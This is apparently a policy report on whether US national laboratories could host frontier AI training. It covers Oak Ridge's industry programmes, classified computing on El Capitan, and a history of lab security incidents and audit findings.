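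Atomic Canyon trained its own model on a computer at Oak Ridge, but on a small scale. The computing centre's director awarded it the time. Oak Ridge now limits such awards to the equivalent of 80,000 GPU-hours on Frontier, which the 25,000 chips that reportedly trained GPT-4 would use up in just over three hours.

### Publishing or paying

Oak Ridge says that most of its projects get computing time at no charge, and it expects those projects to do their best to publish their results in a journal or at a conference. Lockheed Martin, for example, led a team that used Frontier to study how crosswinds disturb the air entering a jet engine, and planned to share the results through the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

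Price does not seem to explain why no company had paid for privacy on Titan by 2016. EnterpriseTech reported a rate of $0.03196 per core-hour. If Oak Ridge counted core-hours the same way for billing as in its usage figures, the average industrial project of 2014 would have cost about $250,000, and all 34 together about $8.4 million. A small engineering firm might have struggled to pay $250,000, but General Electric and Procter & Gamble could easily have afforded it.

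The most likely explanation is that large companies could publish enough to satisfy Oak Ridge without revealing anything important. Or companies with more sensitive problems may never have applied. The figures cover only companies that took part, so they cannot show how many others the publishing requirement deterred.

Strictly proprietary work was probably a small share of industry's computing in 2024. The exact share can't be calculated from the figures in Abraham and colleagues, who divide industry's hours by machine and allocation programme, not by whether the company kept its results. On Frontier, however, 65% of the time awarded to industry came through INCITE and 30% through ALCC, and both normally provide time free of charge. Even so, DOE's waivers for these programmes let companies keep most of their data private.

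ACCEL shows that companies will release some findings in exchange for free computing when they can choose which ones. It is much weaker evidence that an AI developer would do the same, because the developer's main result is a set of weights that it must keep secret.

### How Oak Ridge protects company data

At Oak Ridge, an export control officer first reads the scope of every project and puts it in one of three categories. Category 1 is open research with no proprietary or sensitive data. Category 2 covers projects that use or produce proprietary data or involve technology under moderate export controls. Category 3 adds personal and health information, and technology covered by ITAR, the US rules on exporting military technology.

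The leader of a category 2 or 3 project must join a call with a security officer before Oak Ridge activates the project. Everyone on the project signs a set of rules for sensitive data. Oak Ridge keeps the data in a separate project area and tells users what they may store where.

Much of the other vetting is the same for every project, including open ones. The project leader approves each user. Foreign nationals who are not permanent US residents need approval through the laboratory's personnel access system, while staff check citizens and permanent residents against lists of restricted parties. Anything suspicious goes to the export control officer, who consults the laboratory's counterintelligence office. Users must also prove their identity, for instance to a notary, before the laboratory activates the device that generates their login codes.

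A company with proprietary data gets some extra precautions, but its files are still on a shared machine. Oak Ridge is approved to process proprietary and export-controlled data at the "moderate" security level, the middle of three federal levels.

Oak Ridge has built stronger protection for private health records through its CITADEL framework, which lets researchers use the supercomputers to process them. The National Cancer Institute and Oak Ridge have used CITADEL to train language models on cancer pathology reports, and this training can take hundreds of Summit's nodes. This is a closer precedent for confidential AI training than most of ACCEL's work. The data belong to patients and cancer registries rather than to a company, but the project shows that Oak Ridge can restrict access to a large training job on a shared machine.

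The same assessment describes a weakness that would matter more to an AI developer. Companies usually patch a serious software flaw immediately. Oak Ridge finds this difficult because the centre and its users may have to rebuild their scientific software and test that it still gives correct results. Staff have to decide how to manage the risk in the meantime. Oak Ridge has also begun checking AI datasets for malicious or unwanted material, and plans to examine the language models that users bring to the centre.

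In 2024 Oak Ridge's security team tracked 21 events beyond the usual scans and probes, including newly disclosed software flaws and suspicious behaviour by users. None led to attackers compromising the centre's systems. That is a good result, but it covers only one year at one centre, and only the events the team noticed. The team might miss an intruder who used a stolen login to copy a project's files, because that could look much like an engineer downloading results.

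A lack of public reports of leaks would be even weaker evidence. A company that lost a design would often prefer not to tell its customers and competitors. It might not even know where the thief got the design, which would also be on its own computers. Turbine simulations also may not have attracted the attackers who would want a frontier model. If companies keep coming back, that suggests only that they are satisfied with Oak Ridge's security for the data they choose to bring.

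### Work with the weapons laboratories

Companies have also worked with the NNSA laboratories, usually on joint research projects. Goodyear worked with Sandia on tyres, and in 1997 Intel and other companies funded a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) on extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing very fine circuits on chips. Companies in such projects want the laboratory's scientists and methods at least as much as its machines.

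Computing time was more central to a project that GE described to the House Committee in 2012. Ernest Hall, a chief scientist at GE Global Research, said Livermore had chosen the company for a programme called hpc4energy. GE was to get six months of dedicated access to part of Sierra, then one of the world's most powerful computers. It planned to work with Arizona State and Cornell universities on the physics of fuel injectors in aircraft engines.

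Hall did not say whether GE's part of Sierra was on a classified network, but this seems very unlikely because the subject was commercial, two universities were involved, and GE hoped to apply the method to locomotives and power stations as well. The project is still evidence that a weapons laboratory can reserve part of a large computer for one company for months. Hall wanted DOE to create more programmes like it.

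Livermore also leads DOE's High Performance Computing for Manufacturing programme, which pairs companies with laboratory scientists. One of its projects helped the aerospace company RTX look for a titanium alloy that it could 3D-print without the usual cracking. RTX's researchers thought adding copper would give the metal a stronger grain structure. Balasubramaniam Radhakrishnan, a scientist at Oak Ridge, simulated how those grains form, down to the nanometre.

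The simulations suggested that more copper and niobium made the desired structure more likely. They were detailed enough that RTX trusted them over the results from its own production process, and it began tightening that process to match them. The company hopes to halve the $273 million a year it spends on machining titanium parts. Oak Ridge published the general finding about the ingredients, but RTX still has to master the manufacturing. Livermore leads the programme, but this work ran on Summit, an unclassified machine at Oak Ridge.

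Outside users of a weapons laboratory are also subject to its priorities. In 2010 the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, invited outside scientists to propose experiments and told them to expect about 15% of its time. Reviewers recommended eight of 40 proposals. The successful teams raised money and hired researchers, but by mid-2012 none had received dedicated time on the laser. One had collected data alongside the laboratory's own experiments.

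Livermore was under pressure to achieve ignition, the self-sustaining fusion reaction for which the laser is named, and that goal took precedence. Although these users were academics and the machine was not a computer, an AI developer would face a similar risk if it planned a long training run on equipment that the weapons programme might suddenly need.

### Eli Lilly's paid work at Argonne

The clearest example of strictly proprietary work in the 2012 testimony involved an X-ray source, not a supercomputer. The drug company Eli Lilly uses the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne to see how potential medicines attach to proteins. In 2011 it examined 12,270 crystals there. The work contributed to more than ten of the experimental drugs that Lilly had in clinical trials in 2012.

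Lilly does all of this work under proprietary agreements and pays the full cost of producing the X-rays. It has its own experimental station, with its own staff and robots, and sends the results straight to its research sites, usually within 14 minutes. Lilly must also let outside researchers use up to a quarter of the station's time for free.

This arrangement is more like a private data centre on laboratory land than like ACCEL, because Argonne supplies the beam and Lilly runs the equipment. Lilly has therefore done proprietary work at a DOE laboratory for years without laboratory staff handling most of its data. Proprietary experiments were rare even at the Advanced Photon Source, where they made up only about 2% of the total each year.

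Lilly still disliked its contract. Stephen Wasserman, who directed its work at Argonne, told the committee that X-ray sources in Canada, Britain and France followed a simple rule, "if you pay, you own". The American agreements left it unclear what rights the government might have in an invention. They also required Lilly to report inventions within six months, which Wasserman thought could make them public too early. Lilly had organised its work at Argonne to avoid these problems, though it knew of no case in which DOE had claimed rights in a user's invention.

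The laboratories responded differently. According to Wasserman, managers at the Advanced Photon Source agreed that the contracts needed work, especially for companies with their own equipment. Persis Drell, director of the SLAC laboratory in California, recommended no changes. She said the government deliberately kept some very limited rights even when a user paid in full. The 2016 agreement at Berkeley's supercomputer centre settled ownership in the paying user's favour but kept the six-month deadline.

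Lilly's security standard was also very different from what people now propose for AI. Wasserman said the company had recently done experiments in Canada, Britain, France and China, or would do so soon. Lilly paid to keep its drug research private, yet it was willing to use a Chinese facility. A company's willingness to bring trade secrets to a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory could protect something China badly wanted.

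### What companies wanted changed

The most obvious problem for companies is that there is not enough computing time to meet demand. In 2012 INCITE received requests for about three times as many hours as it could award. Hall said that governments in Europe and Asia were keener to attract industry and that some facilities there aimed to give it 20% of their time. Hall put the American figure at 5–7% for scientific user facilities in general. Industry's share of computing at Oak Ridge has since reached about 14%.

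Tichenor answered that more computing time would not help every company. Large firms with their own experts could use it, but many others needed help from Oak Ridge's staff. Commercial engineering software often ran on no more than a few hundred processor cores, while programs on Oak Ridge's largest machines could use from several thousand to 100,000 or more. The centre was staffed mainly to support INCITE's users, who were among the most experienced in the world. Frontier AI developers would need much less of this help, so their main constraint would be the amount of computing time.

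GE also wanted reviewers to consider a project's technological importance, not only its scientific merit, and had seen some progress at DOE on this. A developer could probably make a strong case for the importance of a frontier training run, but reviewers would find its scientific merit harder to judge if the developer would not reveal its methods.

Hall asked DOE to keep prices as low as possible, including for proprietary research, and pointed out that a global company could take its work elsewhere. Several members of Congress worried instead that companies paid too little. Dana Rohrabacher of California asked whether companies that saved hundreds of millions of dollars through this research should pay more for it or give the government a share of the results. Hall replied that GE spent millions and sometimes billions of its own dollars turning research into a product. Hall also said that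 most of GE's work at the facilities was open for others to use, an argument that a developer that kept its model secret could not make.

Andy Harris, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, asked why foreign applicants could compete on equal terms for American machines. Tichenor said that DOE wanted the best science and that other countries paid for their own researchers to come. GE supported open access, partly because it used similar facilities abroad. Hall wrote that the company had no information security concerns about non-US scientists using the US facilities. GE could take that position because it chose what to bring and did most of its work there in the open. A developer with a frontier model on the same machine would probably want a say in who else could log in.

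## How the laboratories run classified supercomputers

Protecting the government's secrets on the weapons laboratories' classified computers takes much more time, staff and hardware than protecting a company's secrets at Oak Ridge. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, so the weapons laboratories rely on their classified computers to judge whether the weapons still work. The largest of these computers is El Capitan at Livermore.

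### Buying and testing El Capitan

In August 2019 NNSA chose the computer maker Cray to build El Capitan for $600 million and deliver it by late 2022, according to GovCon Wire's *NNSA Taps Cray for $600M Supercomputer Project at Lawrence Livermore Natl Lab* (2019). Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray soon afterwards and took over the job, using AMD processors. The main hardware did not start to arrive until March 2024. The 2019 design called for more than 1.5 billion billion calculations a second, a little over half the finished machine's peak. El Capitan ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer from November 2024 until June 2026, when a Chinese machine took first place, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

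Livermore also had to upgrade the building's power and cooling, which it finished in 2022 for just under $100 million, according to Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan*. The new equipment can supply 85 megawatts, and El Capitan needs at most 34.8, according to Lockwood's *El Capitan*. The machine has 44,544 AMD chips, more than were reportedly used to train GPT-4, and draws a similar amount of power. A weapons laboratory therefore already runs a classified machine on the scale of a frontier training run from a few years ago.

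Starting in 2021, long before El Capitan's main hardware arrived, Livermore installed five small versions of the machine so that its staff and the vendors could find faults early. Livermore uses one of them, Hetchy, to test software updates before installing them on El Capitan. El Capitan runs a version of Linux that Livermore maintains for all three weapons laboratories. Livermore's staff chose it partly because they could then support the machine themselves for at least ten years.

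HPE's workers installed the main machine in the spring of 2024, the first users got access that summer, and Livermore formally accepted it in October. All of this happened on an unclassified network. Before El Capitan could become a classified machine, it had to run at least three unclassified programs from the weapons programme, according to LeGendre and Bertsch's *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (2025). One of these, Ares, simulated how fluids mix. It did four times as much work on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes as on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, Livermore's previous large machine.

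Livermore moved El Capitan to its classified network in March 2025, five months after the machine was accepted and more than five and a half years after it was ordered. Three months before the move, Livermore officials had said it would happen in March, as Salem reported in *Wrap up* (2024).

Other classified machines, including Los Alamos's Venado, also started with unclassified work. When Livermore's Sequoia moved to classified work in 2013, NNSA credited the early scientific runs with preparing it for weapons work, according to Johnston's *Sequoia supercomputer transitions* (2013). This order makes sense because vendors' engineers and outside scientists can find a new machine's faults before it holds anything secret.

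A company could in theory train a model during those unclassified months, and five months would be long enough for many training runs. But Livermore needs much of that time for its own tests. The weights would also be on an ordinary unclassified network, without the protection that makes a weapons laboratory attractive.

At least one older machine, Sandia's Red Storm from the 2000s, could move between classified and unclassified work "with the throw of a few switches", according to HPCwire's *Red Storm Captures Two Benchmarks* (2006). Staff could switch all or part of it. Its processing cabinets contained no hard drives, so staff didn't have to remove disks first. El Capitan has storage built in close to its processors, which makes it fast but would probably make such switching harder.

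The laboratories have bought separate machines for unclassified work. Tuolumne, a smaller machine of the same design as El Capitan, is in the same data centre and runs unclassified research, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Sandia has a third machine of this design, El Dorado, which it uses to prepare weapons software. Some of this duplication results from isolating classified systems, since a researcher without a clearance cannot use El Capitan even when it is idle.

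### Clearances and need to know

Everyone who logs in to a classified machine needs a security clearance. DOE grants clearances only to US citizens aged 18 or over, and holders must accept random drug tests, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*. DOE's two main levels are Q, roughly equivalent to the Defense Department's Top Secret, and L, roughly equivalent to its Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). El Capitan's network holds Restricted Data up to the Secret level, which generally requires a Q clearance even though L is the level comparable to Secret.

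The table gives average waits for a first clearance. The figures for DOE and defence companies come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The last row comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* (2026).

| Cases | Top Secret or equivalent | Secret or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| DOE, whole process, fiscal 2024 | 144–174 days | 82–98 days |
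| Staff of defence companies, whole process, September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days |
| The Pentagon's clearance agency, background investigation only, mid-2026 | 60 days | 40 days |

The first and last rows leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The middle row may include them, because the government is switching to counting every case, so it does not prove that defence companies wait longer than DOE's applicants. Investigations have become much faster than they were when Top Secret ones took 157 days. However, the backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer, and applicants still have to wait for a decision after the investigation ends. For defence companies' Top Secret cases, that decision takes 126 days, just over half the total wait.

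All these figures are rough. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found errors and gaps in the official statistics. For example, agencies do not measure some of the time at the start of the process.

An AI developer without cleared staff should therefore expect to wait roughly five to eight months before most of its staff could work on a machine like El Capitan. Most government workers can start a job sooner on a preliminary decision, but that does not by itself give them access to nuclear secrets. The citizenship rule would be a more serious problem, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and waiting would not make them eligible.

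People with a clearance also need a specific reason to see a piece of information, a requirement known as need to know. Some weapon data fall into special categories, called Sigmas, that require separate approval. Livermore's classified computing centre may hold data in two of these categories, Sigma 15 and Sigma 18.

The three weapons laboratories also each have useful data that they cannot easily share with one another. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing*, they have therefore built a prototype AI model by federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and the sites combine what the model has learned. This is a sensible workaround, but training a frontier model this way would be much harder than training it on one machine with all the data.

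### Buildings and networks

The physical rules are also strict. Phones and other electronics are normally forbidden around El Capitan. A journalist brought a phone in on the day of the machine's dedication in January 2025, two months before it moved to the classified network, as ServeTheHome recounts in *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer*. Some cleared staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have no classified connection in their own offices and have to use workstations in a shared office in another building, according to the laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*.

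Livermore puts most of its unclassified machines in a "collaboration zone", and people can reach most of these from the public internet. A smaller "restricted zone" requires a private network connection and can hold some sensitive but unclassified nuclear information. The Secure Computing Facility, which holds the classified machines, is physically isolated from both zones, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

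Sandia National Laboratories' *Facilities Operation & User Support* describes a dedicated long-distance network that connects the classified machines at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. The laboratories share machines over this network because NNSA does not buy each of them its own copy of every large computer. Cleared staff in New Mexico, for example, can run jobs on El Capitan in California. Sharing saves a lot of money on hardware, but Livermore has to rely on the security of every site from which people can reach El Capitan.

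### Moving files in and out

Users still have to bring in software and data from outside. At Livermore this is fairly easy, and any user can do it with the approval of a local computer coordinator. The user puts a file on an unclassified server, and an electronic one-way link carries it to the classified side, usually within 10 to 15 minutes. Nothing can come back along the link, which is the most important part of the physical separation between the two sides.

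Getting a file out is much more work. The user needs approval from a division or department head, must specify what kinds of file to move, and must renew the permission every year. A derivative classifier, someone with the authority to judge whether material is classified, then checks every file. Staff carry approved files from one system to the other on magnetic tape. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells users to allow one to two hours for this after the review. Nobody can connect to the transfer servers from off site, even through the laboratory's private network.

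These rules would make it difficult to sell a model trained on the classified side. Only text files can leave by the normal route, although Livermore has a special process for images and films. A reviewer can read a page of text and check whether it reveals anything about a warhead, but can't do the same with the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Even if the training text were all unclassified, the laboratory would struggle to prove that the weights contained no secrets, so the model would probably have to stay where it was. That would be a great advantage to someone worried only about theft, but a company that wanted to serve the model to customers would need a new procedure for getting it out.

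A smaller problem would be the delay in getting error messages to specialists without clearances. Engineers who train large models spend a lot of time reading these messages and comparing results. The messages are text, so they could leave the classified system, but these specialists would have to wait for somebody to review each one.

### Approval to operate

Before a laboratory puts a system into use, an official must examine its security and formally accept the remaining risk. This approval, called an authority to operate, is required for unclassified systems as well as classified ones and can take a long time.

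Sandia recently replaced an unclassified research network, which meant getting authority to operate the new one and moving more than 30 customers' systems and 450 devices onto it. Such a project typically takes 18 to 24 months. Sandia finished in seven, but needed 78 people from 12 departments. A new classified network would presumably need at least as much scrutiny. El Capitan joined an existing classified computing centre, which probably helped Livermore move it there within five months of acceptance.

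Frequent changes are awkward under this system, because a change that affects security may need another review. Weapons programs are used to this, and some run on the same machine for years. AI developers keep changing their training software and adding hardware, sometimes mid-run. They would have to agree in advance which changes they could make without another review.

### Destroying the machine

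Laboratories cannot resell a classified supercomputer. Livermore retired Sierra, which came online in 2018, because El Capitan was about 19 times faster and Sierra was no longer worth what it cost to run. (GE was due to use a different computer named Sierra in 2012.) Staff removed the lithium-ion batteries by hand, had the circuit boards and processors shredded, and turned the flash memory into powder, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*.

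Unclassified laboratories destroy storage too. Oak Ridge shredded more than 32,000 hard drives when it retired a storage system called Alpine, because the data on them belonged to its users (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System*, 2024). This practice is good for companies with proprietary data. Livermore, however, shredded processors as well as storage. An AI company that put its own chips in a classified system would probably lose them, and AI chips are expensive enough for this to affect the economics of a training run.

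### Companies as suppliers

Companies are closely involved with these machines, almost always as suppliers. Engineers from HPE and AMD worked with the laboratories' developers in a centre that prepared software for El Capitan. IBM built Sequoia. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Dell had won a contract for smaller systems at all three weapons laboratories and was due to deliver more than 6,000 nodes. Cornelis, which makes networking equipment, helped develop Lynx, a cluster that Livermore put into service in June 2026 partly for classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

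Suppliers get more from this than payment for the hardware. Two Sandia specialists designed the architecture of Red Storm, which Sandia developed with Cray, and by 2006 Cray had sold 15 copies in various sizes to agencies, universities and foreign customers. The companies presumably also trust the laboratories with commercial secrets, such as plans for unreleased chips. But those secrets concern the equipment, and the suppliers do not run their own confidential simulations on the classified machines after delivery.

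Companies can also operate a laboratory. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia for NNSA, so company employees look after classified computers there every day. The secrets on those computers belong to the government.

The clearest example of an outside tenant is the Missile Defense Agency, which planned in early 2008 to shoot down a failing US spy satellite. NNSA let the agency use Sandia's Red Storm supercomputer to simulate the interception. Sandia turned the machine over to this work for a few weeks, and even some of the staff who supported it did not know the mission at first.

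NNSA then had Sandia turn one of its weapons computing facilities into the National Security Computing Center, with Red Storm as its main machine. The centre was for classified work on cyber defence, threats to satellites and similar problems, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *National Security Computing Center open for business*. It could take work up to the top-secret level, insideHPC reported in *DOE dedicates new top secret computing center* (2010). DOE called it a user facility, but it clearly did not meet the Office of Science's rule that such facilities be open to users of any nationality.

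Defence contractors may well have used Red Storm on behalf of a sponsoring agency, but Sandia's announcement names only government users, and a sponsored contractor would still have been working on a government problem with government secrets. The centre shows that a weapons laboratory can make room for an urgent outside project. However, a private company doing its own work would have a much weaker claim to time on the machine than an agency preparing to fire a missile.

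Livermore's access rules do not rule out company staff. They divide users of the classified machines into people from Livermore, from Los Alamos or Sandia, and from elsewhere in DOE, but Livermore divides users of its unclassified machines in much the same way and counts outside collaborators among its own users. A company employee with a clearance and a sponsor at the laboratory might therefore get an account to work on a joint project. The public record shows no company using a classified DOE supercomputer to develop its own secret product, though such work could have been done in secret. The laboratories' decades of classified computing therefore provide no known precedent for hosting an AI developer as a tenant.

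### New machines and a commercial cloud

The next large machines follow the same pattern. In July 2026 NNSA set out plans for two supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission for classified work and Vision for unclassified research. HPE will build both using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and full deployment should come in 2027 and 2028, according to NNSA (2026). A first server was due to arrive for testing in the summer of 2026.

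NNSA expects the chips to run AI agents as well as conventional simulations. Mission will therefore probably suit AI better than most earlier weapons computers, but Nvidia's role is to sell the hardware and help design it. NNSA has not offered either machine to AI companies for training their own models.

A bigger change came in June 2026, when NNSA launched the first cloud system approved across its whole organisation to process Secret Restricted Data, under a deal with Amazon Web Services. Until then, weapons laboratories had largely relied on dedicated government systems for this kind of computing. The new cloud will connect laboratories, factories and other sites, and let their staff use common tools for design, simulation and data analysis. It will also run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission (NNSA, 2026).

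Amazon is still a supplier, and the users are NNSA's own sites. But a cloud company usually provides a continuing service, whereas HPE delivers a machine that the laboratory then runs. The announcement doesn't give the system's price or size. It also doesn't specify where the computers are or how far Amazon's staff operate them, which would matter a lot to anyone who wanted to copy the arrangement for AI.

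The deal somewhat weakens the case for training frontier models at a laboratory. If NNSA will trust a commercial cloud with warhead data, an AI developer might be able to get similar protection from a cloud company instead. If the system held classified information, the developer would still face most of the same rules on clearances and moving files. A system that held only the developer's model weights could use the same isolation and physical security without the citizenship rule or the review by classifiers, although NNSA has not had to approve anything quite like that.

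## Where laboratory security has failed

The weapons laboratories keep their classified computers off the internet, which makes them very hard to attack from outside. This isolation does much less to stop people with authorized access, who account for most of the known cases in which classified information ended up where it should not have. Outside hackers have instead broken into DOE's unclassified systems.

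Nearly all the publicly known security failures involve government files, not company files. They still matter for proprietary work because companies keep their data on unclassified laboratory machines, and auditors have found many weaknesses in DOE's unclassified systems.

### Files that left Los Alamos

In 1999 investigators discovered that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had copied classified files from the laboratory's computers onto unmarked portable media and taken them off site. They found the copies while investigating whether Lee had given warhead secrets to China, which they never proved. Lee pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling nuclear secrets, according to Fox News (2015).

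Also in 2000, Los Alamos lost two hard drives that held nuclear weapon design information for DOE's Nuclear Emergency Search Team. Searchers later found them behind a photocopier. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) describes the drives as temporarily lost, but someone could have copied them without leaving a trace while they were missing.

The 2006 case was more clearly a theft. Police searching a Los Alamos home during a drug investigation found a USB thumb drive and paper documents containing classified material. An employee of a laboratory subcontractor had copied the material and carried it out of a highly classified facility. The laboratory's security had not detected this, and it might never have been discovered without the drug investigation.

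DOE blamed management failures by both the University of California, which had run the laboratory until that year, and its successor, Los Alamos National Security. Government Technology reported that NNSA proposed a $3 million penalty for the university, the largest the department had ever assessed. In July 2007 the Secretary of Energy ordered the new contractor to take 14 actions.

Los Alamos banned portable storage devices from classified computing areas and began more than 100 random searches a day. It also cut the number of vaults and similar rooms holding classified data from 142 to 114, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*. These are sensible measures against someone copying data onto a thumb drive, and they would matter for AI too, because the weights of even a very large model would probably fit on one or two portable drives.

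### The shutdown of 2004

The most expensive of the Los Alamos cases began on 7 July 2004, when staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. The disks had never existed. A week later a laser accident partially blinded a student, and the director then suspended all work at the laboratory except what was considered critical.

GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how managers restarted the laboratory by sorting 384 activities by risk and reviewing each before letting it resume. Even unclassified computer work, which they rated low risk, had to wait for approval. They cleared three-quarters of the low-risk activities by the end of July and the rest by 18 August. Work with classified disks took much longer to resume, and the shutdown did not officially end until May 2005.

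DOE and the FBI both concluded that somebody had recorded bar codes for the two disks without creating the disks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). No secrets had gone missing, but the laboratory's records were so poor that confirming this took months.

Nobody knows what the shutdown cost. Los Alamos estimated $121 million, but it had not tracked how staff spent their time, and it left out most support costs. NNSA meant its figure of $370 million as an upper limit. It counted a whole unit as closed until the unit's last activity restarted, although most of the staff were back at work well before then.

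The government paid nearly all of this. SpaceWar reported that NNSA cut the University of California's fee for the year by $5.8 million. That is less than 5% of the lower estimate. Work on several warheads fell behind, though almost all the affected programmes had caught up by the end of fiscal 2005.

Later in July the Deputy Secretary of Energy extended the shutdown to every DOE site that used such disks until the site had counted them, which cost the other sites about $13 million. Los Alamos destroyed about 15,000 disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults. This made registered disks easier to count, but two years later someone still left the lab with an unregistered thumb drive.

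An AI developer renting an unclassified machine at Los Alamos in 2004 could have lost up to a month of computing time because of a security problem involving someone else's disks. Saved checkpoints would have preserved its work, but it would have been paying for idle chips while its competitors kept training.

### Incidents that rarely become public

Between October 2002 and June 2007, Los Alamos reported 57 incidents, an average of one a month, in which classified information was or may have been compromised. GAO found that 37 were in the most serious class. In one case, the laboratory could not find nine disks and other items after a move between buildings, and DOE concluded that staff had probably destroyed them, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008).

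The other laboratories have had problems too. Lobsenz reported in *DoE Raps Nuke Lab Operators On Errant Classified E-Mails* that DOE counted 356 violations of its rules on classified data in 2007 and warned the operators of all three weapons laboratories about staff who sent sensitive information by unsecured email. According to Zimmerman and Israel (2019), in *Security Enforcement Activities Update*, DOE screened 541 security incidents in fiscal 2018, of which 336 involved classified information, compared with 466 and 192 the year before. The increase could mean that security got worse or that staff reported more of their mistakes.

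Few of these incidents lead to a public document, and those documents can take years to appear. In March 2024 the contractor for the Nevada National Security Sites discovered that staff at its laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, had processed classified information on unapproved computers. Eighteen months later, the Department of Energy (2025) told the contractor that it would investigate. The department did not list an enforcement document on the case until October 2026.

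Other recent cases range from trivial to potentially serious. In August 2025 DOE sent Livermore's contractor an enforcement letter because people had taken unauthorised items into security areas. In July 2026 DOE opened an investigation into a poorly protected classified desktop computer at Pantex, the nuclear weapons assembly plant in Texas, according to its *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026).

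Los Alamos recorded in 2007 that it had shipped a secret item to Nevada. Employees did not notice until December 2012 that the records did not add up, and NNSA fined the contractor $192,500 in 2015 (Bradley, 2015, *NNSA Fines LANL for Violations of Classification Policies*). A spy would try to leave no such discrepancy, so the public cases probably overrepresent careless people and thieves caught by chance.

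### Intrusions from outside

The best-known outside attacks on DOE came through commercial software. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The security firm FireEye discovered the campaign that December while investigating a break-in at its own company. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

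DOE was one of many customers that had installed the compromised software. It disconnected the software and said the malware had reached only its business networks and had not affected national security work, including NNSA's. In 2021 the president ordered federal agencies to improve their cybersecurity, and the government then changed its annual audits to fit the order.

In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. The flaw let them run their own code remotely on a victim's server. According to Salem (2025), in *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, Microsoft traced attacks back to 7 July and named three Chinese groups. The attacks began to affect DOE on 18 July, and NNSA was one of about 400 victims.

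DOE's press secretary confirmed the breach, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). The department said the impact was minimal because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service and had good security systems. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed source who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been taken. But the source spoke within days of the breach, when investigators may not yet have known everything the attackers had copied.

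The following month, hackers used unpatched SharePoint flaws to get into NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether they were Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals, according to Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, which summarises an investigation by CSO Online. The flaws were widely known by August, so this breach is harder to excuse than the first.

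### What auditors found

Audits give a broader view than incidents because auditors look for weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. The most detailed public audit of a classified laboratory network is GAO's 2009 audit of Los Alamos, whose classified network then had more than 3,900 computers and devices and about 3,800 users.

GAO tested five important systems on the network and found significant weaknesses. Los Alamos did not always manage passwords securely, gave users more access than they needed, and sometimes failed to follow NNSA's rules on encryption. Its monitoring did not record some important events. GAO also found vulnerabilities that the laboratory's own tests had missed.

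Even after what Lee and the subcontractor's employee had done, the laboratory did not label individual documents on the network with their classification or keep an inventory of them. It therefore could not tell whether an authorised user was misusing classified files.

Underfunding may have been part of the problem. Los Alamos spent about $433 million on the classified network between fiscal 2001 and 2008, but only $45 million of it on the core security programme. The laboratory said this was too little in the last two of those years, while NNSA said it had funded security according to the risks and the money available. GAO finished the audit in July 2009, seven months after the deadline for the 14 actions that the Secretary had ordered, so the order had not fixed every problem.

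The findings are now 17 years old, and NNSA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations. A 2022 GAO review was less detailed. It found that NNSA had fully implemented four of six basic cyber security practices in its traditional computer systems, which include those for weapons design, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. It also concluded that NNSA had little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information.

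DOE's inspector general, its internal watchdog, audits the department's unclassified systems every year. For fiscal 2024, the auditors tested systems at 29 locations and published the results in *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025). DOE had closed only 19 of 63 earlier recommendations. Including new recommendations, 120 were open at the end of the year.

Many of the problems were basic. Nine locations ran unsupported or out-of-date software on numerous devices. At one, auditors found more than 510 vulnerabilities from missing updates on 10 of the 15 servers they tested in 2023. A year later they found 660 on 17 of 18 servers. Another site had left default passwords on office machines and let anyone on the network open some folders containing sensitive information.

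The auditors looked in more depth at how well six sites prevented data exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a network, and judged none of them effective. This is the most worrying result for an AI developer. Three of the sites were in the bottom two of five levels, meaning that they had at best written down what they should do but did not do it consistently.

The inspector general withholds the names of the 29 sites. They came from across the department, including its environmental clean-up office, and may not have included any of the big supercomputer centres. The audit is therefore not evidence that Frontier is easy to break into, but it does show that DOE sites can have poor security. An AI developer should ask for the results for the particular laboratory it plans to use.

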